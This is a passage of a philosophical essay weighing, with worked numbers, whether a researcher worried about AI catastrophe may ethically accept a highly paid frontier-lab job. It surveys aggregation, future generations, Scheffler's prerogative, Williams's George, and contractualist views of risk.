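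The same formula can describe concern about losses. In the worked example, each person's expected loss is ten cents, and the exponent determines how many people's losses the researcher in effect counts:

| Exponent, k | People counted, in effect | What the loss counts as if θ is 1 | Break-even weight, θ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the sum) | 8 billion | $800 million | 0.00375 |
| 0.68 | 5.4 million | $542,000 | 5.5 |
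| 0.5 (the square root) | 89,000 | $8,900 | 335 |
| 0 (the average) | 1 | 10 cents | 30 million |

A researcher whose concern grows with the square root of the number of people exposed would take the $3 million job even if they cared about a single stranger as much as about themselves, and would still take it if it paid only $9,000.

Andreoni's estimate is too uncertain to determine what a typical researcher should do. Its margin of error runs from about 0.5 to 0.85, and at 0.85 the loss counts as roughly $26 million, so a researcher with a θ of 1 refuses. The estimate also has to be extrapolated very far, from nine recipients to eight billion. In very large populations, one extra person adds almost nothing to concern, which fits Andreoni's remark that people are essentially indifferent to the number of recipients. But with an exponent of 0.68, doubling the population still raises concern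 by 60%, whatever its size.

People who ignore how many people are affected may be making a mistake they would correct if someone pointed it out, or they may not care more about larger groups. Andreoni's experiment is some evidence for the second explanation. The screen showed participants both what each recipient would get and the total for all of them, so those who ignored the total had seen it. Kesternich and her colleagues also displayed the whole group's payoff. However, people can see a number without grasping what it means, and these numbers were only small sums of money.

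Even if the square root describes what people sincerely value, it is hard to defend. It makes one person's life count for less because other people are in danger too, even though that person loses just as much either way. When eight billion people are exposed, someone who would give full weight to a lone stranger's death gives each additional death about 1/179,000 of that weight.

The square-root weight also depends on how someone groups the victims. Eight billion people count as 89,000 as one group, but two groups of four billion count as 63,000 each, or 126,000 together. The same harm therefore seems 41% worse to someone who divides the population in half.

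The result also depends on when the researcher accounts for probability. The $8,900 figure comes from taking the square root of the number who would die in a catastrophe and then multiplying by the probability. If the researcher instead takes the square root of the 80 expected deaths, the loss counts as about nine lives, or $89 million. That is 10,000 times as much, and anyone with a weight above 0.034 would refuse the job. The idea of limited concern doesn't determine which calculation to use.

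Concern that grows with the square root of the number of deaths is more convincing as a description of people than as a principle for them to follow. The best defence of limited concern is that someone who responded to every disaster in proportion to its size would have no time or money left for a life of their own. That is a reason to limit how much a person has to sacrifice, but it doesn't make the billionth death less bad than the first.

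In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, even though it involves far fewer deaths, because the surviving 1% could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time. He expected most people to think the opposite.

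### People who have not been born

A world of a billion people who each lived for a century would have 10 million births a year. Over a billion years that makes 10^16 lives, more than a million for every person alive today. If each of them counts as much as a living person, and never being born is as great a loss as dying, the combined expected loss from taking the job rises from $800 million to $1 quadrillion. The break-even weight then falls to 0.000000003, and refusing the job costs three cents for each expected life saved.

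This weight is slightly below the four billionths at which the researcher would support a slowdown in a survey if only living people counted. Almost anyone with any concern for others should therefore turn down the job. Even if concern grows only with the square root of the number of people, a researcher with a weight above 0.3 still refuses, because the square root of 10^16 is 100 million and the loss counts as $10 million.

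Philosophers disagree about whether those lives should count. On the total view, every good life makes the world better, so the loss of 10^16 of them would be immense. Critics reply that, by the same logic, an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in which everybody flourished. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. People who never exist don't miss anything, so extinction harms only those alive at the time. On these views, the researcher should keep using eight billion as the number of people exposed.

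Parfit's main objection to such views is the non-identity problem. Suppose people today choose to use up the world's resources. Their choice changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a couple of centuries everyone alive owes their existence to it. If their lives are worth living, the choice has made none of them worse off, but it still seems wrong. This is a good reason to care how well future people live, but a weaker reason to think there must be any. Someone could accept the objection and still regard a peaceful, voluntary extinction as no loss.

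Giving less weight to lives further in the future also shrinks the figure. At a discount rate of 1% a year, 10 million births a year forever count as only a billion lives today, fewer than the number of people already alive. But at that rate, one death now counts for more than 140 deaths 500 years from now, and it's hard to see why the date of a death should matter so much.

Allowing for other dangers is easier to justify. The figure of 10^16 assumes that humanity would otherwise survive for a billion years. If other dangers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping out humanity each year, the expected number of future births would be about 10 billion. Counting them as well would only divide the break-even weight by a little more than two. So a researcher who relies on the 10^16 figure must believe that the world will become extremely safe once the danger from AI has passed.

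Extinction caused by AI differs from extinction caused by an asteroid because a civilisation of AI systems might outlive the people who built it. Some utilitarians argue that if those systems were conscious and flourishing, the future would keep most of its value, and that counting it as lost favours the human species for its own sake. Opponents reply that nobody has shown that an AI civilisation would be worth as much as a human one, or anything at all. The argument also depends on the two being almost equal in value. If the AI civilisation were worth 90% as much, the remaining loss would still equal 10^15 human lives. Even if it were worth just as much, eight billion people would still have died.

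A researcher who is unsure which view is right might try to average them. If they give a 1% chance to the view that all 10^16 lives count in full, those lives add 10^14 to the expected total, and the break-even weight is 0.0000003. The decision still depends almost entirely on a view they think is almost certainly wrong.

### Putting a ceiling on the numbers

When a sum has no upper limit, the largest number in the calculation can determine the result. With 10^16 future lives at stake, an impartial researcher should give up $3 million to avoid a three-in-10^17 chance of extinction. Nobody can distinguish that chance from zero, or from an equally tiny chance that refusing the job would cause the extinction. Someone who makes up a larger number of future lives can demand the same sacrifice for an even smaller probability, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

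The simplest remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, but a researcher who ignored any probability below one in a million would ignore the 80 expected deaths in the worked example.

Bounded utility is a less crude solution. It keeps the probabilities and puts a ceiling on how bad any outcome can be. One version counts the loss of N lives as

K × N ÷ (N + K)

where K is the ceiling. While N is far below K, almost every life counts in full. As N grows, the total approaches K but never reaches it.

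With a ceiling of 10 billion, the eight billion people alive today count as 4.4 billion, and the break-even weight in the worked example is 0.0068. If including future generations raises the number of people to 10^16, they count as just under 10 billion, and the break-even weight falls to 0.003, roughly half. Without a ceiling, it would fall by a factor of more than a million.

If the ceiling K is only one million, the deaths of everyone alive count as about a million deaths. The expected loss from the job is then about $100,000, and even a researcher with a θ of 1 would take the job. The ceiling is much lower in the model that Kesternich and colleagues use to explain their experiment, because the weight given to a group levels off after a few people. If it levelled off at ten, the expected loss would be about $1.

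A ceiling also makes some gambles look far too attractive. With K at one million, the certain death of a million people counts as 500,000. So does a coin toss that kills either everyone on Earth or nobody, even though its expected death toll is 4 billion. A researcher with this ceiling would be indifferent between the two. Raising the ceiling to 10 billion makes the comparison much less absurd, because the coin toss is then as bad as the certain death of nearly 3 billion people.

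Jones's model of economic growth also has a ceiling when γ is 2, but that ceiling is easier to accept because a rich person gains less from an extra dollar, whereas the eight-billionth victim of a catastrophe loses as much as the first. A high ceiling may still be a sensible defence against fanaticism, but it is hard to find a principled reason for choosing 10 billion rather than 100 billion.

### Generosity to one person and to everyone

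To predict from a dictator game whether somebody would take the job, economists have to assume that the weight they measure for one stranger applies to each of eight billion people. But Schumacher and his colleagues found that about a quarter of the people who gave most to a single poor recipient took as much as they could from the payers when the costs were large and spread over many people.

One researcher might value a stranger's dollar at 50 cents, with concern that grows as the square root of the number of people affected. Another might value it at half a cent but add up everyone's losses in full. The first would look generous in a dictator game and the second would look mean. Faced with the lab's offer, though, the first would count the harm to others as about $4,500 and accept, while the second would count it as $4 million and refuse.

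A constant weight on the sum of losses describes the second researcher. Describing the first takes at least two numbers, because their weight is 0.5 towards one stranger but only about six millionths towards each of eight billion. Only 17% of the people whose preferences Andreoni estimated cared about the total in the way a constant weight requires. Neither description fits the man in Smith's story, who would sleep soundly after the earthquake but refuse to cause it to save his finger.

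## The moral permission to favour oneself

A strictly impartial standard requires everyone's altruism weight θ to be 1, so that a stranger's loss counts as much as one's own. Consequentialism always applies this standard, because it defines the right act as the one with the best overall outcome. In the worked example, a consequentialist could take the job and keep the money only if the surplus were more than $800 million.

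By the impartial standard, though, taking the job and donating the pay can be better than refusing. Suppose a charity can save a life for $5,000 (an invented figure). A researcher who took the job and gave away the whole $3 million would save 600 people and add 80 expected deaths. On these figures, the researcher would do more harm by keeping the money than by taking the job.

### Singer's demand

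In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people must give up far more for strangers than they usually do. He imagined a passer-by who can save a child from drowning in a pond but will get their clothes dirty. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by must save the child. Singer argued that giving money to save people from famine doesn't differ from this in any way that matters morally, so people must do that too.

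Thomas Hurka surveys the replies in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*. The child is close by and nobody else can help, whereas famine victims are far away and many people could give. One rescue is enough at the pond, but after one donation there is always another stranger in need. Some philosophers conclude that the duty to rescue is separate from the duty to donate, and stronger. They imagine someone who passes the pond while hurrying to make a donation that will save two lives. Many people think this person should stop for the child, even though two people will then die instead of one.

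Singer thinks people should keep giving until another gift would hurt them as much as it would help anyone else. He recognises that his example of a child drowning in a pond can't show that people must give this much. To show that, he would need to start from a case where someone obviously had to give up both legs for a stranger, and there is no such case.

Critics object that this standard demands too much. It implies that watching television for an evening is wrong if the viewer could have helped at a food bank, and that helping at the food bank is wrong if they could have done more good by delivering medicine abroad. It also requires people to give up their lives whenever that would save two others. Most people think that morality leaves some room for a life of one's own, and that the largest sacrifices are admirable but optional.

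*Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* describes a reply by the philosopher David Sobel. Joe could save Sally's life by giving her a kidney. Requiring him to do so is hard on Joe, but letting him refuse is much harder on Sally, who dies. Hurka answers that only the burden on the person who has a duty can make it too demanding. This answer is reasonable in the case of Joe, who didn't damage Sally's kidneys, but less convincing for a researcher who would add to the danger other people face.

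### Scheffler's prerogative

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) looks for a position between consequentialism and egoism. People care about their own projects far more than an impartial observer would, and he thinks morality should make some allowance for this. He rejects the idea of letting each person do whatever they like with half their time, because it would split everyone into "a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist". A researcher could then do anything at work, as long as they acted for the general good at home.

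His own proposal lets people give extra weight to their interests in every decision, up to a fixed multiple. Kagan (1984), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, called the original wording "garbled" and restated it using the letter M, which Scheffler later adopted. People may do what they prefer unless there is an alternative that is better overall and for which

loss to others > M × cost to oneself

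The loss to others is what other people lose if the person takes the preferred option, and the cost to oneself is what the person would give up by choosing the better alternative. If M is 1, the rule is ordinary consequentialism, and if M is infinite, it is egoism. Scheffler doesn't give M a value, and he leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them. People may always choose the best overall outcome, so the rule never forbids generosity.

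In the worked example, taking the job costs other people an expected $800 million and refusing it costs the researcher $3 million, so the rule permits taking the job only if M is at least 800 ÷ 3, or about 267. Multiplying one's own interests by M has the same effect as multiplying everyone else's by 1/M, so this threshold is the reciprocal of the break-even weight of 0.00375.

It is hard to judge whether 267 is too high without seeing what it implies elsewhere. If a stranger's life is worth $10 million, each value of M also sets a price above which a person may let a stranger die:

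| M | Smallest surplus that makes the job permissible | Price above which one may let a stranger die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800 million | $10 million |
| 10 | $80 million | $1 million |
| 267 | $3 million | $37,500 |
| 1,000 | $800,000 | $10,000 |
| 50,000 | $16,000 | $200 |

Kagan observes that most people think they needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger. If they are right, M is at least 1,000 and the researcher may take the job. The pond case sets an upper limit, because anyone who thinks a passer-by must ruin a $200 suit to save the child must accept an M below 50,000. That limit would still permit the job in the worked example, but not if the researcher's marginal risk were 10 microdooms, which would require an M of about 267,000.

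People may also think they needn't pay the $10,000 because there are always more strangers to save, and someone who paid for each would soon have nothing left. Hurka describes a view on which the multiple grows as a person's past sacrifices add up, so that the demands eventually stop. But a researcher may turn down an offer like this only once or twice in a lifetime, which makes refusing more like the pond than famine relief. An M of 1,000 may therefore be too generous to the researcher, and the table shows that taking the job is impermissible if M is below 267.

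### Why a permission is not a motive

The two formulas match, but θ describes how much a person cares about others, while M limits how far they may favour themselves. A researcher with a θ of 0.5 won't want the $3 million job even if M is 1,000 and taking it is permissible, while one with a θ of 0.001 will take it even if M is 100 and doing so is wrong. Measuring a θ of 0.001 in every AI researcher would therefore not show that M is 1,000.

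Kagan thinks Scheffler never properly explains how people's tendency to favour themselves could make it permissible to do so. If morality allowed whatever people were going to do anyway, that would be "a quick road to egoism". Kagan suggests two ways to fill the gap, though he isn't sure either works. One is that a duty people can't bring themselves to follow may not be a real duty. The other is that commitments and close relationships are valuable, and people couldn't have them if they always had to be impartial. Neither gives much support to a researcher who wants the money. Some people give up fortunes over the risk from AI, so people can bring themselves to refuse the money, and friendships rarely depend on having an extra $3 million.

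A permission also differs from a motive because it leaves both choices open, whereas the altruism formula makes one choice best unless its two sides are equal. Hurka and Esther Shubert treat the permission to favour oneself as having its own weight, much as a duty does. If it allows someone to take one unit of benefit for themselves when they could have given a stranger ten, it also allows them to take it when they could have given nine or eight. They are never wrong to give up the benefit, so a researcher who refuses a permissible job has made no mistake, even if they gave up a lot.

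### The rich uncle

Kagan's main objection is that a rule like this also lets people harm others for gain. His argument has four premises:

- The rule depends on how much other people lose, and ignores whether the person causes the loss or only fails to prevent it.
- People needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, so M must be large enough for $10,000 to outweigh a death.
- Someone who kills a rich uncle to inherit $10,000 also gains $10,000 at the cost of one death.
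- If the gain and the loss are the same in both cases, the rule must treat them alike.

The rule therefore permits the murder. A smaller M would forbid it, but would also require people to pay $10,000 to save a stranger. A ban on harming people would solve the problem, but Scheffler had argued against the usual kind, which forbids a person to commit one murder even when that is the only way to prevent five. He found it hard to explain why anyone who objects to murder should want more murders to happen.

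Scheffler replied in a 1992 essay, which he later revised and added to the book. He points out that the example compares an uncle with a stranger, and that many people might accept a duty to pay $10,000 to stop someone from murdering their uncle. More importantly, the murderer gains much less than $10,000, because the money comes with horror, shame and the risk of prison. People also tend to mind losing money they already have more than missing out on the same amount. Passing up the inheritance is therefore a much smaller sacrifice than paying to save the stranger.

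He adds that everyone would be far worse off if people generally killed for profit than if they generally kept their savings, which is roughly how people live now. Widespread killing for profit would be close to a war of all against all.

Scheffler sees a gap in each reply. A psychopath might feel no horror or shame, and Scheffler's rule judges acts one at a time, while no single murder starts a war of all against all. He therefore considers a "no-harm" version of the rule, which lets people favour themselves only if they don't harm anyone by doing so. Unlike the usual ban on harming, this version still permits a harm that leads to the best overall outcome. In its favour, he says that people find a rule against harming easier to learn and obey than a rule that requires them to prevent harm. He thinks this argument has considerable force, but he claims only that the no-harm version is coherent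 and that there may be a good reason to adopt it.

### Adding to a risk

Suppose a researcher works at a bank and receives two offers. A frontier lab would pay $3 million more than the bank, and the work there would add 80 expected deaths. A safety institute would pay $3 million less, and the work there would prevent 80 expected deaths. With an M of 1,000, the original rule lets the researcher turn down the institute or join the lab. The no-harm version also lets them turn down the institute, because doing so only fails to prevent a risk rather than adding to one, but it forbids the lab job at any salary if working there counts as harming people.

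Scheffler's point about the hidden downsides of murder for the murderer gives this researcher little reason to hold back. Nobody goes to prison for joining a lab, and many people will admire them for it. They will probably feel little horror either, since they can't picture the victims and most likely there won't be any. So almost all of the $3 million is a real gain. They don't have the money yet, which may matter slightly, because missing out on it would hurt less than taking a pay cut to join the institute. This doesn't apply to someone who already works at the lab.

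Scheffler's point about general practices applies much more strongly. If 10,000 researchers each gain $3 million from building AI, together they gain $30 billion. If AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, the expected loss to everyone else is about $8 quadrillion, or 267,000 times as much. The excuse that someone else would fill the job also doesn't apply when the practice is judged as a whole. But judging whole practices means giving up the act-by-act test, and he admits that he hasn't worked out how to balance personal interests against the general good at the level of rules.

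The no-harm version depends on what counts as harm. The researcher's work would most likely hurt nobody, and it could cause a catastrophe only in combination with many other people's decisions. Still, building the system is plainly something the researcher does, so it is hard to describe as just a failure to prevent harm. Counting every added risk as harm would be too strict, since that would forbid driving to a restaurant. The no-harm version therefore has to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, perhaps partly by whether people consent to them.

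A compromise is to treat harming as worse than failing to help, without forbidding it. If causing a death requires ten times as much justification as failing to prevent one, a person with an M of 1,000 for refusing help has an M of only 100 for doing harm. The lab job needs an M of 267, so it is no longer permissible for that person.

Philosophers disagree about whether costs to oneself can ever justify harming someone else. Hurka describes three positions:

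- Costs to oneself count, but the duty not to harm is much stronger than the duty to help. If killing an innocent person were permissible only to save 100 strangers, it might be permissible to save 90 people when the killer is one of them.
- Costs to oneself never count. An act of killing that would be wrong if it saved a stranger is just as wrong if it saves the killer.
- Costs to oneself count in some cases. A person in the path of a runaway trolley may turn it onto a track where it will kill a bystander, but may not throw someone in front of it.

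The third position seems not to help the researcher, even though they would be causing deaths as a side effect and not using anyone as a means. The person who turns the trolley is saving their own life, and it is hard to believe that they would be permitted to turn it for $3 million.

### George the chemist

In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), Bernard Williams told the story of George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work, partly because of poor health. According to the University of Notre Dame's teaching page *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either,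 but points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival who would pursue the work with more enthusiasm.

George's income and his children's welfare are both reasons to accept the job. So is the public interest, because he would hold the research back. Utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, therefore requires him to take it. Williams thought this requirement absurd. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) distinguishes his two complaints: that utilitarianism makes George responsible for what his rival would do, and that it requires him to give up his integrity by treating his deepest convictions as one more preference to add to the total.

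George has a self-interested reason to accept the job, but his integrity is a reason to refuse it. A researcher who thinks AI may kill everyone and joins a frontier lab for the money can't appeal to integrity in George's sense, because they are taking the kind of job he refused. They also need the money less than George does, and in the worked example their work increases the danger.

Integrity can favour the lab job for a different researcher, who has spent years trying to understand intelligence and believes that building AI is worthwhile. But a sincere commitment isn't enough to justify what someone does. Scheffler mentions a sadist who tortures political prisoners for a living and a mercenary who kills for the highest bidder. Both might be true to themselves, but he sees no reason for morality to permit their projects. Kagan points out that the rule doesn't exclude such projects, because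 M multiplies any interest.

The prerogative also fits George's own view badly. It can permit him to refuse even though refusing leaves him poorer, because it protects everything a person naturally wants, including the good of someone else. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, therefore calls it a morality of "personal concerns". But it also permits George to accept, since accepting has the best overall outcome. As Hurka notes, George thinks it would be wrong for anyone to help develop these weapons, not merely that he may refuse, and a permission can't express that.

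### Livelihood, vocation, wealth and status

The multiple M need not be the same for all of a researcher's interests. On one view that Hurka describes, it rises with what the person stands to lose. Someone might be free to avoid a headache only if helping would do less than five times as much good, but free to keep their legs even if helping would do almost twenty times as much, and their life even if it would do almost thirty times as much. These figures are only illustrations, but all are far below 267.

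**Livelihood.** On this view, an interest in having enough to live on should count for a lot. George could reasonably appeal to it, since his children are suffering. Most AI researchers could not, because they could refuse the lab and still get a well-paid job elsewhere. Exceptions include a researcher who would lose the right to stay in the country without the lab's sponsorship.

Richer researchers need a larger M to justify taking the job, because extra money benefits them less. Under logarithmic utility, a researcher who already has $100 million needs an M of about 12,500. If the permitted M also shrinks when less is at stake for the researcher, the job is even harder to justify.

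**Vocation.** Some philosophers think people have a special permission to choose the main course of their lives. Hurka gives the example of someone who picks one career when another would help others slightly more and require no extra sacrifice. Most people would surely allow that, but this person only does a little less good, whereas someone who takes a frontier lab job may put people in danger. Many researchers could also pursue the same interests at a university, so the appeal to vocation is most persuasive when the work is possible only at a frontier lab.

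Of the career payoffs, status has the weakest claim. A job is prestigious partly because other people wanted it and didn't get it, so some of the standing a researcher gains is a loss to rivals. The rule should count that loss along with the risk.

A researcher might also plan to make up for the lab job later, by spending four years there and then moving to AI safety. The philosopher Douglas Portmore offers some support for this. He argues that a choice is rational if it belongs to a possible plan of life that strikes a reasonable balance between one's own interests and those of others, so someone may relax today and volunteer tomorrow, or the other way round. But he is discussing when to help people, and endangering them for a year is different from putting off helping them. If the work contributes to a catastrophe in the third year, the researcher will never have the safety career that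 was meant to balance it. And because the plan only has to be possible, a researcher could justify one more year at the lab every year and never leave. Portmore partly guards against this by requiring people to treat the good of others as an important aim in the life they actually lead.

Hurka suggests that people who have wrongly put themselves first for years may have less permission to do so again, and that this may be why some feel a need to "give back" when they retire. If a researcher was wrong to spend the last four years at a frontier lab, the fortune they made there weakens their permission to stay for another four.

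## Imposing a small risk on everyone

In the worked example, the researcher's job gives every person on Earth an extra one-in-100-million chance of death. That costs each of them ten cents in expectation, while refusing the job would cost the researcher $3 million. If the researcher had to justify the job to one stranger at a time, each stranger's complaint about the risk would be far weaker than the researcher's complaint about giving up the job. But the expected death toll across everyone is still 80.

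Contractualism, a major theory of ethics that T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), compares people one at a time. It holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allows it. People can object only on their own behalf, so a million weak objections don't add up to a strong one.

*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) gives an example that shows why contractualism is attractive. A driverless train is heading for a man lying unconscious on the track. A bystander can stop it, but everyone on board will then be late. Adding up the passengers' inconvenience implies that the bystander should let the man die if the train carries enough people. Most people think the bystander must stop the train however many passengers it carries. Contractualism explains this judgment by comparing the man's loss of his life with each passenger's loss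 of a little time.

The same reasoning helps the researcher, who would lose far more by refusing the job than any one stranger loses if they accept it.

### Judging by each person's prospects

Contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint is when the harm may never happen. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends the ex ante view, on which the strength of a complaint depends on the risk each person faces beforehand. Suppose a vaccine would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease and give each of them a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a side effect. About 100 children would die. But before the vaccine is given, its expected benefit to each child outweighs the risk, so on this view nobody has a complaint and the programme is permissible.

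The ex ante view weighs a stranger's expected loss of ten cents against the researcher's gain of $3 million. On this view, taking the job would be impermissible only if it raised the chance of catastrophe by more than 30 percentage points. A purely selfish researcher would refuse the job at the same threshold, because the researcher's own expected loss is the same as a stranger's.

Contractualists test general principles, though, and a principle that lets this researcher take the job also lets others take similar jobs. If 10,000 researchers together create a 10% chance of catastrophe, everyone else faces the full 10% risk. At $10 million a life, that is an expected loss of $1 million, still less than the $3 million each researcher gains. But the $10 million figure comes from very small risks. Few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of death for $1 million, and a researcher who turned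 down the job would still have a good one elsewhere. A stranger could therefore reasonably reject the principle, even if they could hardly object to any one researcher who followed it.

The ex ante view also makes too much depend on whether anyone knows who the victims are. Suppose the lab gave the researcher the names of 80 people who would die as a result of the hire. Hardly anyone would think $3 million justified this. Now suppose a lottery will pick the 80 from everyone in the world after the researcher signs the contract. Just as many people will die, but each person's risk is only one in 100 million, so the ex ante view permits the job.

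In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) regards an objection of this kind as decisive. In one example, a rescuer can save either Ted, a Californian, or 800 people who will be chosen by lottery from eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, so the ex ante view favours saving Ted.

Frick accepts that the rescuer should save the 800. According to Francis, Frick treats the ex ante view as one part of morality and holds that a separate reason to promote people's wellbeing can outweigh it. So Frick's full view doesn't necessarily permit the researcher's job. Francis replies that if reasons of wellbeing can settle such cases correctly, it isn't clear what the ex ante part adds.

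Joe Horton has a related objection, which Francis also discusses. Suppose we must let either one randomly chosen Californian die or everyone in Texas have a migraine. The ex ante view can favour preventing the migraines, because each Californian's risk is small. Horton finds it bizarre to hold that enough migraines could outweigh the death of a random person when no number could outweigh the death of a named one.

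Francis answers that people already accept similar small risks imposed on everyone. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and in-flight entertainment systems make up between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to spending, making these systems kills roughly 100 to 330 people a year, yet it's far from obvious that airlines should remove the screens. If the factories that make them instead killed a few known people with a rare allergy, the case for closing them would be much stronger.

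Most passengers have probably never thought about these deaths, so their acceptance is weak evidence that the deaths are acceptable. The screens also entertain many people, while the $3 million benefits only the researcher.

### Judging by who actually dies

On the ex post view, the complaint that matters belongs to whoever ends up harmed. A child who dies from the vaccine has lost a whole life, and that child's complaint is no weaker because the vaccine was a good bet beforehand.

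Barbara Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012) that this "proves too much". She imagines people who know in advance how each principle will affect them. Someone who learns that they will die building a bridge would reject any principle that allowed its construction, since nobody would volunteer for certain death to ease traffic. Nearly every useful activity eventually kills somebody, so someone could veto almost any activity for the same reason.

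Fried thinks the ex ante view has the opposite fault and proves too little. When everyone has the same chance of gaining or losing, the principle that is best for each person beforehand is usually the one with the largest total benefit. Contractualists are then adding gains and losses together, which they had hoped to avoid. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents much the same dilemma.

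Her criticism of the ex ante view doesn't apply to the researcher's choice, because the gains and losses are unevenly spread. Eight billion people share the risk, and one person gets the salary. The ex ante view gives a very different answer here from adding up everyone's gains and losses, because it permits a job whose total loss to everyone is 267 times the researcher's gain.

### Either nobody dies or everybody does

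Suppose the researcher's work released a chemical that gave each of eight billion people an independent one-in-100-million chance of dying. The death toll would almost certainly be between 50 and 110. On the ex post view, the job is impermissible because the researcher must justify it to people who will lose their lives for someone else's $3 million.

An AI catastrophe is different because the risks are correlated. The researcher's decision has a one-in-100-million chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody. The expected number of deaths is 80, the same as if the risks were independent, but with AI it isn't realistic that about 80 people would die.

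Curran argues that it matters a great deal whether the risks to different people are independent or correlated. She imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either save ten patients or pay for research on AI security. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that AI kills all 100 million people in a country, so it saves 50 lives in expectation. If the 100 million risks were independent, Arthur could tell the patients that saving them would have meant about 50 other people dying. He can't say this when the risks are correlated, because almost certainly nobody else would have died. Curran concludes that an ex post contractualist must discount each of the 100 million complaints by the improbability of the catastrophe, and that Arthur should save the patients.

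Her argument is about whom to help, but the same discount applies to the researcher's choice. It reduces each stranger's complaint about dying to ten cents, so taking the job is now permissible on the ex post view as well. Even if harming people is a thousand times worse than failing to help them, the strongest complaint is worth only $100.

*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska, 2025) defends a similar distinction. Contractualists want to justify their acts to actual people, and Zameska argues that they should give priority to complaints they know somebody will have. The researcher will definitely lose $3 million by refusing, whereas there may never be any victims of the catastrophe.

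These arguments make it easier to justify a small chance of killing everybody than the near-certain deaths of a few dozen people. They also make a one-in-100-million risk to one stranger as hard to justify as the same risk to all of humanity, because in both cases the strongest complaint any one person has is worth ten cents.

Curran's point about what Arthur can tell the patients is also less persuasive when someone creates a risk. Driving drunk is wrong even if the driver gets home safely and can truthfully say that nobody died, as they could have predicted before setting out.

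Francis has a more direct argument against treating correlated risks differently. In the lottery with Ted, the New Yorkers' claims must count, or the rescuer wouldn't have to save the 800. Suppose instead that the lottery has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight million New Yorkers and otherwise kills nobody. Each New Yorker's chance of dying is still one in 10,000. If the strength of a person's claim depends only on what happens to that person, as most contractualists believe, that claim can't become negligible just because the others would die at the same time.

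Francis therefore proposes a two-step test. A claim is worth considering if the possible harm to the person is serious enough, however unlikely. Francis then weighs the claims that pass by expected loss and adds them up. Eight billion people might die, so all their claims pass, and together they total $800 million, compared with the researcher's $3 million.

| Test | About 80 scattered deaths, almost certain | A one-in-100-million chance that everyone dies |
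|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, comparing people one at a time | Permits the job | Permits the job |
| Ex post, comparing people one at a time | Forbids it | Permits it |
| Francis's test | Forbids it | Forbids it |

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) suggests discounting complaints by the objective risk of harm rather than by how likely the harm seems to the person deciding. For AI, the two could differ greatly. If a design leads to catastrophe whenever somebody builds it, the objective risk from building it is 100%, even if its developers think it is 1%. People would have an overwhelming complaint against building that design and no complaint against building one that never leads to catastrophe, but a researcher would have no way to tell which kind they were building.

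### Why driving is different

A researcher might point out that people impose small risks on one another all the time. According to Francis, Americans suffer roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips, and people don't think it is wrong to drive to a pharmacy. A risk of one in 100 million sounds even safer.

However, the driving figure is the total risk to everyone a trip might kill, while the job figure is the risk to each of eight billion people. A car trip causes one ten-millionth of a death on average, so the job's 80 expected deaths equal those from 800 million trips.

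Driving is also fairer than AI development. A pedestrian endangered by a driver today may drive tomorrow, and even people who never drive rely on ambulances and deliveries. Air passengers choose to fly, and the pilot shares their risk. With AI, a few thousand people at the frontier labs expose everyone else to what they build, including people like a farmer in Malawi, who imposes no comparable risk on the researchers.

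The farmer may still benefit. If the researcher's work is worth more than ten cents to every person on Earth, everyone gains on balance, and on the ex ante view nobody has a complaint. Better medicine could easily be worth that much. But if the whole field carries a 10% risk, AI would have to be worth at least $1 million to each person, and anyone who expected to gain less could object. Researchers also have to measure risks and benefits in the same way. If they think their work adds almost nothing to the risk because someone else would do it, they must accept that it adds almost nothing to the benefits either.

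### Paying people for the risk

Drivers carry insurance so that the people they injure receive compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why victims should be compensated. On that view, if a risk was fair to everyone beforehand, nobody has a complaint, even the people who are later injured.

Compensation would have to be paid in advance, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it after human extinction, and the victims of a permanent loss of human control probably couldn't collect it. If the researcher shared the whole $3 million among eight billion people, each would get less than a twentieth of a cent for bearing a risk valued at ten cents.

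The companies couldn't afford to compensate everyone either. Paying each person $1 million for a 10% risk would cost $8 quadrillion, about 80 times what the world economy produces in a year. The companies could offer people a share of the profits, but unless the profits were enormous, this would compensate them for only a small part of the risk.

### Asking permission

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Olle Häggström, the mathematician who criticised Bostrom's case for haste, imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that is starting to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Any sensible passenger would say no, because saving five minutes is not worth a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

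Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and was then about to release GPT-5. He thinks three differences give Altman more reason for restraint. The driver knows the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable estimate for AI. Far more lives depend on Altman's decision. Altman has also asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking, whereas the driver at least asks. Häggström acknowledges that a useful AI system is worth much more than five minutes, but he thinks the difference in what could go wrong is even greater.

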